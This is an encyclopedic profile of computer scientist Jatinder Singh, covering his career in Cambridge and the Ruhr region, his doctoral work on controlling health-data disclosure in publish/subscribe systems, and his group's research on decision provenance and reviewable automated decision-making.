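# Jatinder Singh: career, research group and work on accountable computer systems

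## Who is Jatinder Singh, and where does he work?

Jatinder (Jat) Singh is a computer scientist who works on how technology can comply with the law and how the people behind it can answer for what it does. In Germany, he is a professor at the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC-Trust), part of an alliance of three universities in the Ruhr region, and his chair is at one of them, the University of Duisburg-Essen. In England, he is a Research Professor in the University of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. In his University of Cambridge biography, *Jat Singh*, he describes leading a single research group, Compliant and Accountable Systems, across both places.

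Jatinder Singh is a university professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen, with an office in Duisburg, according to its staff directory (*Personensuche*). He is also a Research Professor at the University of Cambridge, according to his department page there. In January 2026, RC Trust welcomed Zoe Kahn as a postdoctoral researcher to work with him in the group (RC Trust, 2026).

RC-Trust brings together researchers in machine learning, data science, cybersecurity and psychology who study how to make AI trustworthy where safety is at stake. Its director, Nicole Krämer, studies how people come to trust machines. In the University Alliance Ruhr's *Trustworthy Data Science and Security*, she describes the aim as helping users reach "a degree of trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness". The centre labels Singh's profile "Law", although his doctorate is in computer science.

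### Distributed systems, accountability and audit

Singh trained in distributed systems, which are sets of computers that work together over a network, each holding only some of the data and doing only some of the work. They are common in healthcare, where a doctor's surgery, a hospital laboratory and a pharmacy may each manage their own computers but send each other prescriptions and test results.

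Accountability is a relationship between people or organisations in which one must explain and answer for its conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. A computer cannot be a party to that relationship because penalties such as fines or dismissal would have no useful effect on it. "Accountable system" is therefore shorthand for a system designed and managed so that others can hold the people responsible for it to account. One way to do this is through an audit, in which an auditor examines records of what a system and its operators did, either to check them against rules or to find out what went wrong.

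Suppose a patient discovers that an insurer holds a test result it should never have had. An investigator will want to know which computer sent the result, when, on whose instruction and under what rule. In a distributed system, that information may not all be on one machine. The laboratory's log might show that it sent the result to the hospital, and the hospital's log might show that it sent a copy to a billing company. If the billing company kept no log, the investigator can't trace the result any further.

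Even complete logs would show only what happened. The law determines whether the hospital was entitled to pass the result on, whether it or its software supplier owed the patient a duty, and who can order a remedy. But a ban on disclosure does little for the patient if nobody can find out that a disclosure took place. The law also limits what a log may contain and who may read it, because a detailed log of who received which test results is itself a sensitive record about patients.

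As a doctoral student, Singh linked legal responsibility for data to the design of computer systems. In *Controlling the dissemination and disclosure of healthcare events*, Singh (2010) called audit "essential for accountability". He also pointed out that people who handle health data have a legal and moral responsibility to keep it confidential, and that health organisations share this responsibility because they provide the infrastructure. He concluded that engineers must build infrastructure that lets those responsible for information control where it goes. Partly for this reason, he objected to running everything from a central data service. Such a service reduces the autonomy of local institutions, which he thought diminishes accountability and makes wrongful disclosures more likely and more damaging.

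### Education and career

Besides his university work, Singh has held jobs at large and small IT service companies, run a medical IT start-up and worked as a consultant. Much of this work was for health services and the courts, which he describes as "areas with strong governance requirements". His biographies give no dates for it, though the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group's *Team* page mentions "several years" of commercial experience.

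He says he has also "studied some law", but he doesn't name a university or degree, and this does not mean he qualified as a lawyer. Colleagues with doctorates in law, including Jennifer Cobbe and Heleen Janssen, have worked with him in the group.

The first firm date in Singh's career is September 2009, when he submitted his PhD dissertation at Cambridge as a member of St John's College. Jean Bacon supervised the dissertation, which was about controlling who receives health information as it moves between institutions. The university's computer science department, then called the Computer Laboratory, published it as a technical report in February 2010.

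The order of his later Cambridge titles is clearer than their dates. An older biography, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Jat Singh*, lists him as Senior Research Fellow and Affiliated Lecturer in the computer science department, and as Senior Research Associate at the Centre for Science and Policy itself, a Cambridge body that connects researchers with policymakers. He then became Principal Research Associate, or "Principal Research Associate in Technology and Law" in another University of Cambridge biography. In RC Trust's *Prof. Jat Singh*, written when he was new to the German centre, he says that title is roughly equal to Research Professor, so his present Cambridge title may be less of a promotion than it sounds.

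Singh had been appointed in Germany by 2 December 2024, when Ruhr University Bochum's *27 Professors Already Appointed* (2024) listed him among the University Alliance Ruhr's new professors. The alliance's undated page *Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security* lists him among the centre's members from Duisburg-Essen. His title was at first Professor for Accountability of Data Science and Security Systems, but the Duisburg-Essen directory now uses the name of his research group instead.

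Singh was one of the first 27 research professors recruited by the alliance of Duisburg-Essen, Ruhr University Bochum and TU Dortmund University, and one of six who went to RC-Trust. The alliance is creating more than 50 of these professorships with money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It selects professors for scientific excellence and their potential to work across disciplines, and offers them lighter teaching duties.

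Singh still works at Cambridge, which lists him as a Research Professor, although two sources imply that he has left. Ruhr University Bochum's December 2024 announcement describes him as "prev. University of Cambridge", and RC-Trust's profile puts his Cambridge work in the past tense. A 2024 conference programme, which included his talk *Tech Regulation Readiness*, gave both affiliations.

### Government and advisory work

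Singh's best-documented work inside government is a secondment to the E-infrastructure Leadership Council. "E-infrastructure" meant the computing resources that research and industry use, including networks, data stores, software and the skills to use them. The British government set up the council in March 2012 to advise on e-infrastructure and develop a national strategy for it, with particular attention to high-performance computing. It disbanded the council in November 2017, according to the government's page on the *E-infrastructure Leadership Council*.

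Cambridge lent Singh to the secretariat of the E-Infrastructure Leadership Council, the staff who organised the council's business. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills hosted him, though his biographies call it BEIS, the name of the department that replaced it in 2016. The minutes of the council's tenth meeting, on 24 March 2015, list him in the secretariat with one colleague, Claire Devereux (E-Infrastructure Leadership Council, 2015). The council's members were university scientists, officials from public funding bodies, and people from companies such as Intel, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline.

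Part of that meeting dealt with a topic close to his own field, privacy in cloud computing, where organisations keep and process data on machines that another company runs. Oz Parchment, who chaired a task force the council had commissioned on the subject, said that combining datasets adds value but also raises privacy and security risks and makes the data harder to manage. The task force regarded transparency as a key concern and suggested that some form of accreditation for cloud services might help. Because other parts of government were already working on related questions, council members suggested that the task force rework its report to point to those efforts.

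A second task force, led by Mike Payne, was looking at the quality of scientific software. Members discussed a traffic-light indicator that would show users how well a program suited a particular purpose and how well its makers supported it, without rating it good or bad. They also heard that the Alan Turing Institute, the planned national institute for data science, would start with £40 million from the government and £5 million from universities.

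None of these proposals can be attributed to Singh. The minutes record no remarks by him, and the secretariat's tasks from the meeting were practical, such as putting the software reports online and circulating slides. The secondment did allow him to be present while officials, scientists and companies worked out national policy on computing.

The Centre for Science and Policy adds that Singh served on advisory councils for the business department and for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. It does not say when he served on the Authority's council or what he advised on. In his current biography, he refers more generally to advisory and outreach work with government, regulators and civil society groups.

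Singh also addresses the people who build systems. In his 2024 conference talk, he discussed the growing body of rules that affect AI. He said these rules apply differently across fields but generally require practitioners to identify and deal with risks. He added that managing risk could encourage more responsible development, and so lead to better innovation, as well as satisfy the law.

### Fellowships and the Trust and Technology Initiative

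Singh became a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, which now covers AI as well as data science. He co-led a strand of research there on accountability, inclusion and rights, according to an undated University of Cambridge biography. When he joined RC-Trust, he also held a fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British public funder of research in those subjects.

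Singh co-chaired the Trust and Technology Initiative, a network that the University of Cambridge launched in autumn 2018. The initiative lists his co-chair as Simon Moore, a professor in the same department who teaches computer architecture. The Centre for Science and Policy describes the initiative's subject as "the dynamics of trust and distrust in relation to internet technologies, society and power". The initiative aimed to influence technology while researchers and developers were still working on it, and to support informed and critical voices in public debate.

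Singh still held the Turing fellowship, the EPSRC fellowship and the co-chair when he wrote his first RC-Trust profile. His current biography omits all three, so they are probably past roles, though many pages about him still list one or more as current.

### Teaching

For several years Singh taught computer science students at the University of Cambridge about law. His module, *Technology and law*, was open to fourth-year undergraduates and to students on the MPhil in Advanced Computer Science, a one-year master's degree. In 2018–19 it ran for eight two-hour sessions with at most 12 students, and Singh taught it with Cobbe, Janssen and Ian Wassell. It covered data protection, privacy, liability, human rights, surveillance and "algorithmic accountability", the question of who is responsible for decisions that software makes or influences.

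The University of Cambridge module at first aimed to teach legal concepts and what they mean in practice for people who design systems, and students needed a master's-level course in computer security to get in. A year later it was called *Technology, law and society*, and undergraduate security courses were enough. By 2021–22, when Cobbe was Singh's only co-teacher, the university had added the aim of encouraging engineering that is "more responsible and socially-aware".

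Singh's page still lists him as running the module, but the module is not on the University of Cambridge's *MPhil ACS* list for 2025–26 or the university's list for 2026–27. The newer list includes a course on security, privacy and accountability in AI-driven connected devices, which Richard Mortier and Vadim Safronov teach. Singh still invites students at every level to do projects with him, on subjects including automated decision-making, data protection and digital art.

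## What did he build with Jean Bacon at Cambridge?

Jean Bacon, a professor in Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, studied how large distributed systems can exchange data securely. Singh did his PhD in her research group, Opera. There he built Interaction Control, a layer of rules that determines who may receive health information, in what form and in what circumstances.

In his thesis, Singh credits David Eyers with "almost a supervisory role", thanks Ken Moody for his criticism, and says that Luis Vargas's work influenced his own. Vargas, Bacon and Moody had extended the PostgreSQL database to relay messages as well as store data, and Singh built his rules on top of that system.

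### The problem of sharing health data

If a patient falls seriously ill at home, the emergency services and the family doctor need to know at once. But health data is confidential, and most of the organisations involved in a patient's care need only part of it. For example, a pharmacist needs to know which drug to dispense, but not the symptoms that led to the prescription.

The information each organisation should receive also depends on the circumstances. A hospital might let a nurse see only the records of patients on her own ward, but relax that rule in an emergency. The usual standard in the National Health Service (NHS) was "need to know", which meant disclosing only the information a situation required.

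At the time, the NHS in England was building large shared databases of patient records. Singh cited a survey in which 81% of respondents opposed storing their local surgery's data in these databases. He wanted each organisation to keep its own data and send out parts of it under its own rules.

### How publish/subscribe works

Singh chose publish/subscribe to carry the data, in which senders publish events and receivers get the kinds they have asked for. An event is a message about something that has happened, such as a new prescription or a sensor reading. A network of servers called brokers relays the events.

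In the version Singh used, a message travels as follows:

1. A publisher, such as a heart monitor, sends its broker an advertisement for the kind of event it may publish. The brokers pass the advertisement along, and each one notes where it came from.
2. A subscriber, such as a doctor's computer, tells its own broker what kind of event it wants. It can add a filter, such as "only heart rates above 90".
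3. The brokers send this subscription back along the advertisement's path towards the publisher.
4. When the monitor publishes a reading, each broker checks it against the subscriptions it holds and forwards it only where there is a match.

The monitor doesn't need a list of everyone who might want its readings, and the doctor's computer doesn't need the address of every monitor, so it's easier to add a new clinic or device. The brokers can also reduce traffic by carrying a single copy of an event most of the way and duplicating it only where the paths divide.

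The same separation makes access control hard, because a sender that has no information about who will receive an event can't check whether they should. The set of receivers can change from one event to the next, and the brokers along the route also handle the data.

Other researchers had proposed encrypting events and giving keys only to authorised receivers. Singh thought this unsuitable for health data, which stays sensitive even after a patient's death. If someone stole a key or broke the encryption years later, they could read every old event they had kept. He therefore wanted brokers to send even encrypted events only to recipients entitled to read them.

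### The rules of Interaction Control

Interaction Control puts the rules in the broker. Every message has to pass through a broker, so an application can't avoid the rules, and its programmers don't have to write their own. Singh defined three main kinds of rule.

**Request authorisation** determines whether someone may publish a type of event or subscribe to it. The broker checks the person's credentials, such as registration as a doctor, and the circumstances of the request. A rule can require a doctor to name the patient, so that the broker can check that the doctor is treating them. The broker can also monitor this condition and, if the treatment ends, recheck the request and close the channel unless another rule allows it.

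**Imposed conditions** filter the events that pass through an authorised channel. They work like a subscriber's own filter, but the organisation sets them. The broker delivers an event only when all of the organisation's conditions and all of the subscriber's hold.

The organisation can hide these conditions, because a condition can itself reveal confidential information. If a doctor learned that a rule blocked news of one patient's HIV treatment, he could guess that the patient had HIV. But Singh acknowledged that when conditions are hidden, a doctor may assume that he is seeing everything and draw the wrong conclusion.

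**Transformations** change an event or create a new one from it. A broker might remove a name, replace an exact location with a region or add an address from its database. It can do this when an event arrives or just before delivering it to a particular subscriber. It applies the filters after the transformation, so nobody can use a transformation to get around them.

### The prescribing example

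Singh's main example is a nurse who visits a patient at home and prescribes a drug. The nurse's phone publishes one "prescribe" event, which contains the patient's details, the drug and dose, and the nurse's notes on symptoms. The broker at the patient's surgery then produces the other versions.

| Recipient | What the broker sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's doctor | The full event | Nothing |
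| The Electronic Prescription Service, which handles dispensing | Patient's details, drug and prescriber | Symptoms, notes and observations |
| The auditor, for controlled drugs only | Drug and prescriber | Patient's identity and medical details |

Stricter laws apply to controlled drugs, such as those derived from morphine, and an official auditor monitors who supplies them. When a nurse prescribes one, the broker creates an extra event for the auditor that omits the patient's details. If the nurse is investigated, the auditor can receive the full events, provided the patient has consented. Singh noted that this protected patients more than the law required, since the regulations implied that auditors could see everything.

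The example also shows why he wanted the rules in one place. Pharmacists were then lobbying to see patients' clinical information. If the law changed to allow this, a surgery could add or replace a rule at its broker without changing the software on nurses' phones.

### Testing it against ordinary publish/subscribe

Singh tested the prescribing example on a simulated surgery with 1,000 patients, four doctors and five nurses. Each nurse published 1,000 prescriptions, and he averaged the results over ten runs. He compared this with the same database and broker without his rules, where the nurse's software had to publish two or three events per prescription, one for each level of detail.

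Interaction Control took 6.48 milliseconds to process a prescription and all its versions, compared with 9.82 for the ordinary system. Checking rules and transforming events took extra time, and the ordinary system handled the original "prescribe" event slightly faster. But the ordinary system had to receive, store and match every version in full. Interaction Control received one event and made the other versions partway through, so they skipped some of those steps.

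Database transactions, which ensure that a failure doesn't leave an event lost or half processed, took up almost two-thirds of the processing time. This helps explain why extra transformations added so little time. When every drug was a controlled drug, the broker delivered about 71% more messages than when none was, but took only about 14% longer.

Singh then simulated a hospital, with brokers for three wards, the dispensary and outside organisations. With Interaction Control, the brokers sent 47,600 events to each other, compared with 74,200 under the ordinary system, and total processing time fell by a third. The brokers could send one full event most of the way and create the smaller versions near the people who needed them.

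The saving came from an example in which several recipients needed different versions of the same event. Singh said that other uses could be slower, so these results don't show that access control generally makes publish/subscribe faster. The ordinary system was also less secure, because the test assumed that its subscribers would ask only for what they were allowed to see.

In a second test, Singh examined what happens when circumstances change. He simulated ten patients by replaying recordings from a wearable heart and breathing sensor. Doctors normally saw a summary with the patient's location blurred. In an emergency, the rules let them see the exact location and a live trace of the heart's electrical activity. With ten separate subscribers to each trace, the broker began to slow down when about seven patients were in an emergency at once, though Singh saw no difference on the doctors'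 screens.

### Audit and replay

The audit chapter of Singh's thesis is the closest to his later research on tracing data through connected systems. It begins with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's four kinds of constraint on behaviour: legal, social, economic and architectural. Singh argued that audit supports these constraints by providing evidence of what people did, and that people may behave differently if they know someone could check.

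Besides the messages they sent and received, his brokers logged each event before and after a transformation, the rules that applied, the requests they refused and every change to a rule, including who made it. They could also keep a history of the circumstances on which the rules depended. If a broker sent a patient's exact location to the wrong doctor, an investigator would need both the log and this history to tell whether the rule was badly written or was sound but relied on a false report of an emergency.

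Such a log is sensitive, so Singh suggested showing investigators only part of it, such as who received information about a patient but not the information itself. He also suggested recording what the auditors looked at. Brokers could raise alerts in real time, for instance if a surgeon requested data while on holiday.

He then put the stored events to a new use, which he called event replay. Ordinary publish/subscribe delivers only new events, but sometimes an old one becomes important. In his example, a nurse works for several health institutions, and her patients start falling ill. Once she is officially under investigation, the auditor requests all her past prescriptions. The request goes to every broker that has handled this kind of event. Each broker searches its own records and applies the rules to the present situation, so the auditor can now receive details that the same rules withheld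 before.

Replay can also be automatic. For example, when a patient has an emergency, a broker could send the care team the previous two hours of sensor readings in full. But a replay may be incomplete if a broker has gone offline or deleted its old events. Singh left the question of how replay affects the system's speed for later work.

### Working across several organisations

Singh developed these ideas alongside the group's wider work on systems that several organisations share. *Access Control in Publish/Subscribe Systems* (Bacon, Eyers and colleagues, 2008), which he co-wrote, describes a network in which each organisation manages its own users and some brokers can't be trusted with all the data. To limit what each broker could read, they encrypted parts of an event separately. In one example, London police cameras publish sightings of vehicles. The office that collects the city's congestion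 charge can decrypt the number plate but not the location, so it can bill drivers without learning where they went.

They presented Interaction Control as an alternative for data that stays sensitive for a long time. *Policy-based Information Sharing in Publish/Subscribe Middleware*, another 2008 paper, by Singh, Vargas and colleagues, contains an early version. That version already had the prescribing example, the transformations and the imposed conditions, but the broker always hid those conditions from subscribers. The thesis made hiding them optional.

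The mature design also has rules for which brokers may connect and which advertisements and subscriptions they may pass on (Singh, Eyers and Bacon, *Disclosure Control in Multi-Domain Publish/Subscribe Systems*, 2011). Each broker applies its own organisation's rules to the next recipient, whether that is a person's computer or another broker. A hospital therefore decides what to send to a surgery, which then decides what to pass on.

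This matches a view of responsibility in which an organisation meets its duty if it discloses data appropriately, and the recipient then becomes responsible for protecting it. In the thesis, Singh called this a "pass-the-buck approach". It makes clear who is responsible at each step, but the hospital has no technical means of stopping the surgery from misusing the data, so it depends on the law and the surgery's own rules.

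### Limits of the design

Interaction Control also depends on some trust in brokers. Singh assumed that each organisation controlled its own brokers and that users could trust the one they connected to, but not that brokers trusted one another, even within one organisation. If someone took over a user's broker or gave it a bad rule, it could disclose data from every application that used it. Singh accepted that a mistake in a broker might do more harm than one in a single application, but expected organisations to check a few central rules more carefully.

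Those rules take work to write, and they can conflict. One rule might apply to all doctors while another makes an exception for a particular doctor. Singh designed a method that checks whether each pair of rules could apply at once and warns the author if so. The author can then rewrite them, set an order or let one override the other. He didn't want software to settle conflicts by itself, because in healthcare a wrong choice could keep vital information from someone treating a patient.

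His system also depended on things it didn't provide, including event definitions shared by all the organisations and a reliable way to identify every user. It was only a prototype. He drew its requirements from laws, nursing manuals and NHS documents, but never tested it with real clinical workloads, and he didn't know whether doctors and patients would find the rules easy to set. When he finished the thesis, he and his colleagues were making the prototype faster and more robust for a project on health and lifestyle monitoring.

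## How did he move into law, and what does his research group do?

Singh moved into law gradually, by studying who controls data after it leaves the system that collected it. His PhD dealt with health organisations that each ran their own message servers. From 2013 he worked on cloud computing and the Internet of Things, the network of objects such as heart monitors, cars and heating controls that collect and exchange data. A single reading from one of these objects may pass through the systems of several companies in several countries, so it is harder to tell which company is responsible for it.

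### From cloud security to legal responsibility

Singh was a postdoctoral researcher on CloudSafetyNet, a project that Jean Bacon led at Cambridge with a partner team at Imperial College London. It ran from January 2013 to June 2016. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *CloudSafetyNet* page gives the example of a local council that runs two programs in the cloud, one for unemployment benefits and one for parking fines. Both use the electoral roll, and the problem is how to guarantee that information about someone's benefits never reaches the parking program.

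Cloud companies usually protected customers from each other by keeping their programs completely separate. But complete separation also prevents useful sharing. The project team instead attached tags to data and programs, a method known as information flow control. Before any data moves, the operating system compares two kinds of tag:

- **Secrecy tags** mark data as confidential. The destination must have every secrecy tag that the source has.
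- **Integrity tags** mark data as reliable. The source must have every integrity tag that the destination has.

If the council gives its benefits data a secrecy tag that the parking program lacks, the operating system blocks the transfer. Both programs can still read the untagged electoral roll. An authorised program can remove a tag, for example after anonymising the data.

The team released this as free software called CamFlow, which also logs every attempted transfer, including those it blocks. If someone alleges a leak, the log can support or refute the allegation. In an interview, *Safety in the clouds*, Bacon said that programs could run on CamFlow unchanged.

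CamFlow controlled transfers within one operating system. To cover transfers between machines, Singh and his colleagues added the same tags to their middleware, the software that carries data between applications over a network. This work was unfinished when the grant ended. Bacon also said that a cloud company's operating system could be trusted to enforce the tags, but the operating systems on household devices could not.

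That middleware, SBUS, was also the subject of *Tutorial* (2014), a paper by Singh, Bacon and Eyers about who should decide what a device is used for. They pointed out that people were starting to use hospital monitoring equipment to look after their own health. Designers can't foresee every such use, so the three argued for keeping the rules on a program's use outside the program itself, as Interaction Control had done. SBUS let an authorised outside program connect or disconnect others as circumstances changed, but both sides had to permit a connection.

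Some of those rules would come from the law, and Singh was soon working with lawyers. Computer scientists at Cambridge and lawyers at Queen Mary University of London set up the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre with money from Microsoft. CSaP, the Cambridge policy centre where Singh also worked, dates the research centre to April 2014. According to Queen Mary's *Launch of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre*, the centre's researchers began with proposals for clouds confined to one country or region. Singh wrote about a Europe-only cloud with lawyers including Christopher Millard and Ian Walden. Meanwhile, the CloudSafetyNet team experimented with tags that could keep Europeans' personal data in Europe.

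By 2015, responsibility had become an explicit part of his research. *Twenty Security Considerations for Cloud-Supported Internet of Things* (Singh, Pasquier and colleagues, 2015) lists mostly technical issues, such as encryption and attacks by hijacked devices. But three are about law: how to prove compliance, where data may be stored, and who is responsible for a service built from other services.

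Singh and colleagues gave the example of Heroku, a platform on which companies build applications and which itself runs on Amazon's machines. Other firms may store or analyse the logs. The legal duties these companies owe to each other and to users can be unclear. As a first step, the researchers wanted cloud companies to reveal more about how their services fit together. They also wanted logs that follow a person's data, since most cloud logs recorded only the state of the machines.

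In 2016 Singh, Walden, Jon Crowcroft and Bacon considered who is responsible for what machine-learning software does, since it derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. Their title, *Responsibility & Machine Learning: Part of a Process*, presents the learned model as one part of a wider process. Singh later cited the paper when he argued that investigators should examine how people built a model and the systems around it, as well as the model itself.

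### Decision provenance

Provenance is a record of where data came from, what happened to it and where it went. Scientists keep such records so that others can repeat their work. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using them for accountability. Decision provenance means recording how data flows into, through and out of connected systems, so that people can trace decisions and their effects. Manufacturers track parts through a supply chain in a similar way.

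Most technical research on accountability then focused on algorithms, particularly whether they were fair and whether anyone could explain their results. Singh, Cobbe and Norval thought this left out an earlier problem. When many systems contribute to a decision, an investigator must first find out which ones were involved and who ran them.

They described a chain in which one model's predictions feed another model, which then triggers an action, and suggested a smart home as a possible case. Suppose an elderly man wears a health wristband and has automatic heating:

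1. The wristband sends his skin temperature to its manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer's model infers that he is too hot and stores this result in a database.
3. A heating company's software reads the result and gets a forecast from a weather service.
4. The heating company's model combines the two and turns the heating off.

The man wakes up in a freezing house. A full record would show which organisations sent and received the data at each step, and how each one processed it. It could also include the system's settings, what staff did, the sources of each model's training data, and any conditions on data use, such as the man's consent.

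An investigator could start with the command that turned off the heating and work backwards. She might find that the forecast was correct but the wristband had been sending impossible temperatures for a week. That would lead her to the manufacturer and might help clear the weather service. She could then work forwards from the faulty readings to find other services that had used them. She could also check whether the man had agreed to share his temperature with the heating company.

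The record would show what went into the heating model and what came out, but not necessarily why the model responded as it did. The investigator would have to examine the model to learn that. Software also can't observe why an engineer chose the training data, so somebody would have to write the reasons down. The record also wouldn't establish whether the wristband's manufacturer was legally liable.

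Companies could also use these records to prevent harm. For example, their software could refuse data once permission to use it had expired, or stop a model from processing data very different from what it was trained on. Users could get a warning if an app began sending data to a new advertising network.

There are two main ways to collect provenance. Programmers can write recording instructions into each application, which keeps the record small but misses anything they didn't plan for. Or the operating system can record every flow it detects, which misses less but can produce enormous, complicated records. Singh and colleagues expected most systems to need both. They suggested summarising and compressing the records, and said an organisation could already benefit from recording flows within its own systems.

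These records raise privacy concerns because, like the audit logs in Singh's thesis, they are sensitive. Keeping them may also create new legal duties. The authors suggested that each organisation could hold its own records and control who sees them, with wider access for regulators in some circumstances. Investigators could then search across these separate records. How long to keep them remained an open question.

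**Trust.** The wristband's manufacturer might be tempted to omit or alter records that could be used as evidence against it. The authors pointed out that companies also have a reason to keep good records, which can show that they did nothing wrong. They proposed common standards, secure logs and technical checks that the recording software is working properly.

These replies identify possible solutions, but the paper includes no working system or measurements. The trust problem seems the hardest, because a single company that keeps poor records can break the chain for everyone else. The authors recognised that records must be consistent and reliable across all the organisations involved, even if those organisations have competing interests.

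### The group and its funding

*Decision Provenance* is also the earliest dated mention of the Compliant and Accountable Systems group, which all three authors listed as their affiliation in 2018. The group includes lawyers and computer scientists, and some members have trained in both fields. Anna Ida Hudig, for example, has one bachelor's degree in law and another with a major in artificial intelligence.

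Three grants account for much of the group's work on accountability, according to Singh's University of Cambridge page:

| Project | Funder | Partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a legally-compliant Internet of Things | EPSRC | None listed | Controlling and auditing data flows between connected devices |
| Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems (RAInS) | EPSRC | Universities of Aberdeen and Oxford | Accountability, and especially audit, in AI systems |
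| Internet of Stings | Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator | Imperial College London | Data leaking from household devices, ways to block it, and the legal implications |

The publications in RAInS's *Academic results* range in topic from virtual reality systems that investigators can audit to racial bias in software that detects harmful tweets. In a 2019 project, Norval and Singh explored using voice assistants to let people ask about the logs and provenance of automated environments. This addressed another difficulty with decision provenance, that most people can't read the records.

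Companies have funded some of the group's research too. The insurer Aviva paid for Michelle Lee's PhD on fairness in machine learning. Singh and Crowcroft supervised the PhD while she worked part-time at Deloitte. Microsoft helped fund *Decision Provenance* through the cloud research centre.

An older line-up on the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group's website gives the backgrounds of Singh's main collaborators there:

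- **Jennifer Cobbe** has a master's degree and a PhD in law from Queen's University Belfast. She brought legal expertise to the work on provenance and automated decisions, and also coordinated the Trust and Technology Initiative. She later became an assistant professor in Cambridge's Faculty of Law.
- **Chris Norval** has a PhD from the University of Dundee in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. He spent two years as a data scientist in the games industry before he joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher.
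- **Heleen Janssen** has a PhD in law from Maastricht University. She advised on policy and drafted legislation at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior from 2004 to 2018, then joined the group. She has also worked at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law.

Michael Veale, an academic at University College London's Faculty of Laws, is not a member of the group but has written with Cobbe and Singh about algorithmic supply chains. He combines technology law with a technical understanding of machine learning.

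### Start-ups and personal data stores

The lawyers and computer scientists also jointly studied how data protection law works in practice. Norval, Janssen, Cobbe and Singh interviewed British technology start-ups as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. In *Data Protection and Tech Startups* (2021), they reported a gap between what the firms were doing and what the law required, including misconceptions about the rules. They argued that start-ups need more support and scrutiny, because their early decisions can shape how others use a new technology for years. The interviews can't show how common these misconceptions are among start-ups in general.

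The same four researchers, with Janssen as lead author, examined personal data stores. These are devices or online accounts in which people keep their own data and decide which companies may use it. Supporters hope these stores will give people more control than they have when each company keeps its own copy.

*Decentralized Data Processing* (2020) is a legal analysis whose main finding is that personal data stores leave it unclear who is responsible under the GDPR. The regulation places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A data store's provider, the companies that use the data and the user may all influence those decisions.

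The authors also found that the design of these stores can restrict the legal grounds for using data. The GDPR provides six grounds, but a store that requires its owner's approval for every use is built around those that involve the owner directly, such as consent or a contract. It may have no good way to handle a use that the law allows without the owner's agreement.

### Advice to the competition regulator

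In March 2021 the group advised the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, which had asked for information on how algorithms can harm consumers. Cobbe and Singh signed the response, the Compliant and Accountable Systems research group's *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm* (2021). It made five points:

1. **Review the whole process.** The CMA had concentrated on technology. Cobbe and Singh said that regulators also need information about the people and organisations involved, from the decision to commission a system through to its everyday use. They recommended their framework for this, reviewability.
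2. **Be careful with fairness software.** Some free tools claim to help developers find and reduce bias. The group's research had found large gaps between these tools and what developers needed. Some developers worried that the tools made a complicated problem look easy to fix, and Cobbe and Singh warned that companies might use them as proof that they had dealt with bias.
3. **Regulate recommender systems.** The software that chooses what people see can affect their news, shopping, job opportunities and energy prices. This gives a lot of power to the companies that run it, especially those that dominate a market.
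4. **Look at manipulative design.** "Dark patterns" are interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Cobbe and Singh said that these had received too little attention, and cited a German regulator's action over interface design as an example of pushing back.
5. **Look beneath consumer services.** Many apps that seem to compete with one another run on the same few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies can therefore shape what other businesses offer, and consumers may find it almost impossible to avoid them.

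The last point applied especially to ready-made AI that companies rent over the internet for tasks such as translation or face recognition. If such a service is biased, the bias can spread to every business that uses it. Cobbe and Singh added that customers could set up these services cheaply and on a large scale, with few checks on their identity or purpose.

The CMA's question suited the group's existing research, and all seven papers Cobbe and Singh cited were by its members and their co-authors. The evidence for the five points varied. The point about fairness tools drew on research with developers, while the warning that AI services would become the main way companies used AI was a prediction.

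## What have he and his co-authors proposed for holding AI systems to account?

The group's advice to the competition regulator began by recommending reviewability, a framework that Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Lee and Singh had published that year. Reviewability means designing an automated decision process, including its human and organisational steps, so that it leaves the records people need to review it. Singh and other co-authors have since worked on two problems that make such records hard to get: several companies may share the process, and some of the instructions that steer an AI system may be secret.

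### Looking beyond the model

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) accepted that explanations of a model can help engineers but thought them too narrow for regulators and courts. An explanation might show which facts about a person most influenced a result, but many faults begin outside the model, such as when an organisation uses it for an unsuitable purpose. Explanations can also shift the work of finding a fault onto the person affected, who often cannot choose whether a model assesses her.

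They took their alternative from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. In a judicial review, a court generally asks whether an official reached a decision lawfully, rather than whether the decision was right. The official must, for instance, have considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, so courts are used to judging decisions without a full account of the official's thinking.

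Cobbe and colleagues argued that people could review automated decisions in a similar way. To check whether a system relied on irrelevant information, a reviewer could look at the factors its designers chose, its training data and the data entered in a particular case. The reviewer wouldn't need to understand every calculation in between. Cobbe and colleagues wanted companies to adopt this approach too, but did not propose holding them to the legal standards for public bodies.

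### The four stages, applied to a rent subsidy

One of their examples comes from Australia, where an applicant asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies. The request was refused because the system was an outside supplier's intellectual property. The authors don't work through the case, but their four stages suggest what a housing agency in that position should record.

| Stage | Steps | Records the housing agency would need |
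|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Why it automated the calculation, which tenants might lose out, and what the supplier agreed to disclose |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the data on rents and incomes came from, which factors the developers chose, and how they tested for errors |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The figures entered for this applicant, the software version, the result, and anything an official changed |
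| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked the system, what they found, and what the agency told the applicant |

Suppose the system gives a tenant too little because it treats a one-off payment as regular income. She might learn from an explanation of the model that income was the most important factor, which would be true but not much help. The decision-making records would show the figure the system used. The model-building records might show that the developers had chosen to treat all payments alike, and the commissioning records would show whether the agency had asked for that. An investigator could then work out whether the agency or its supplier should answer for the mistake.

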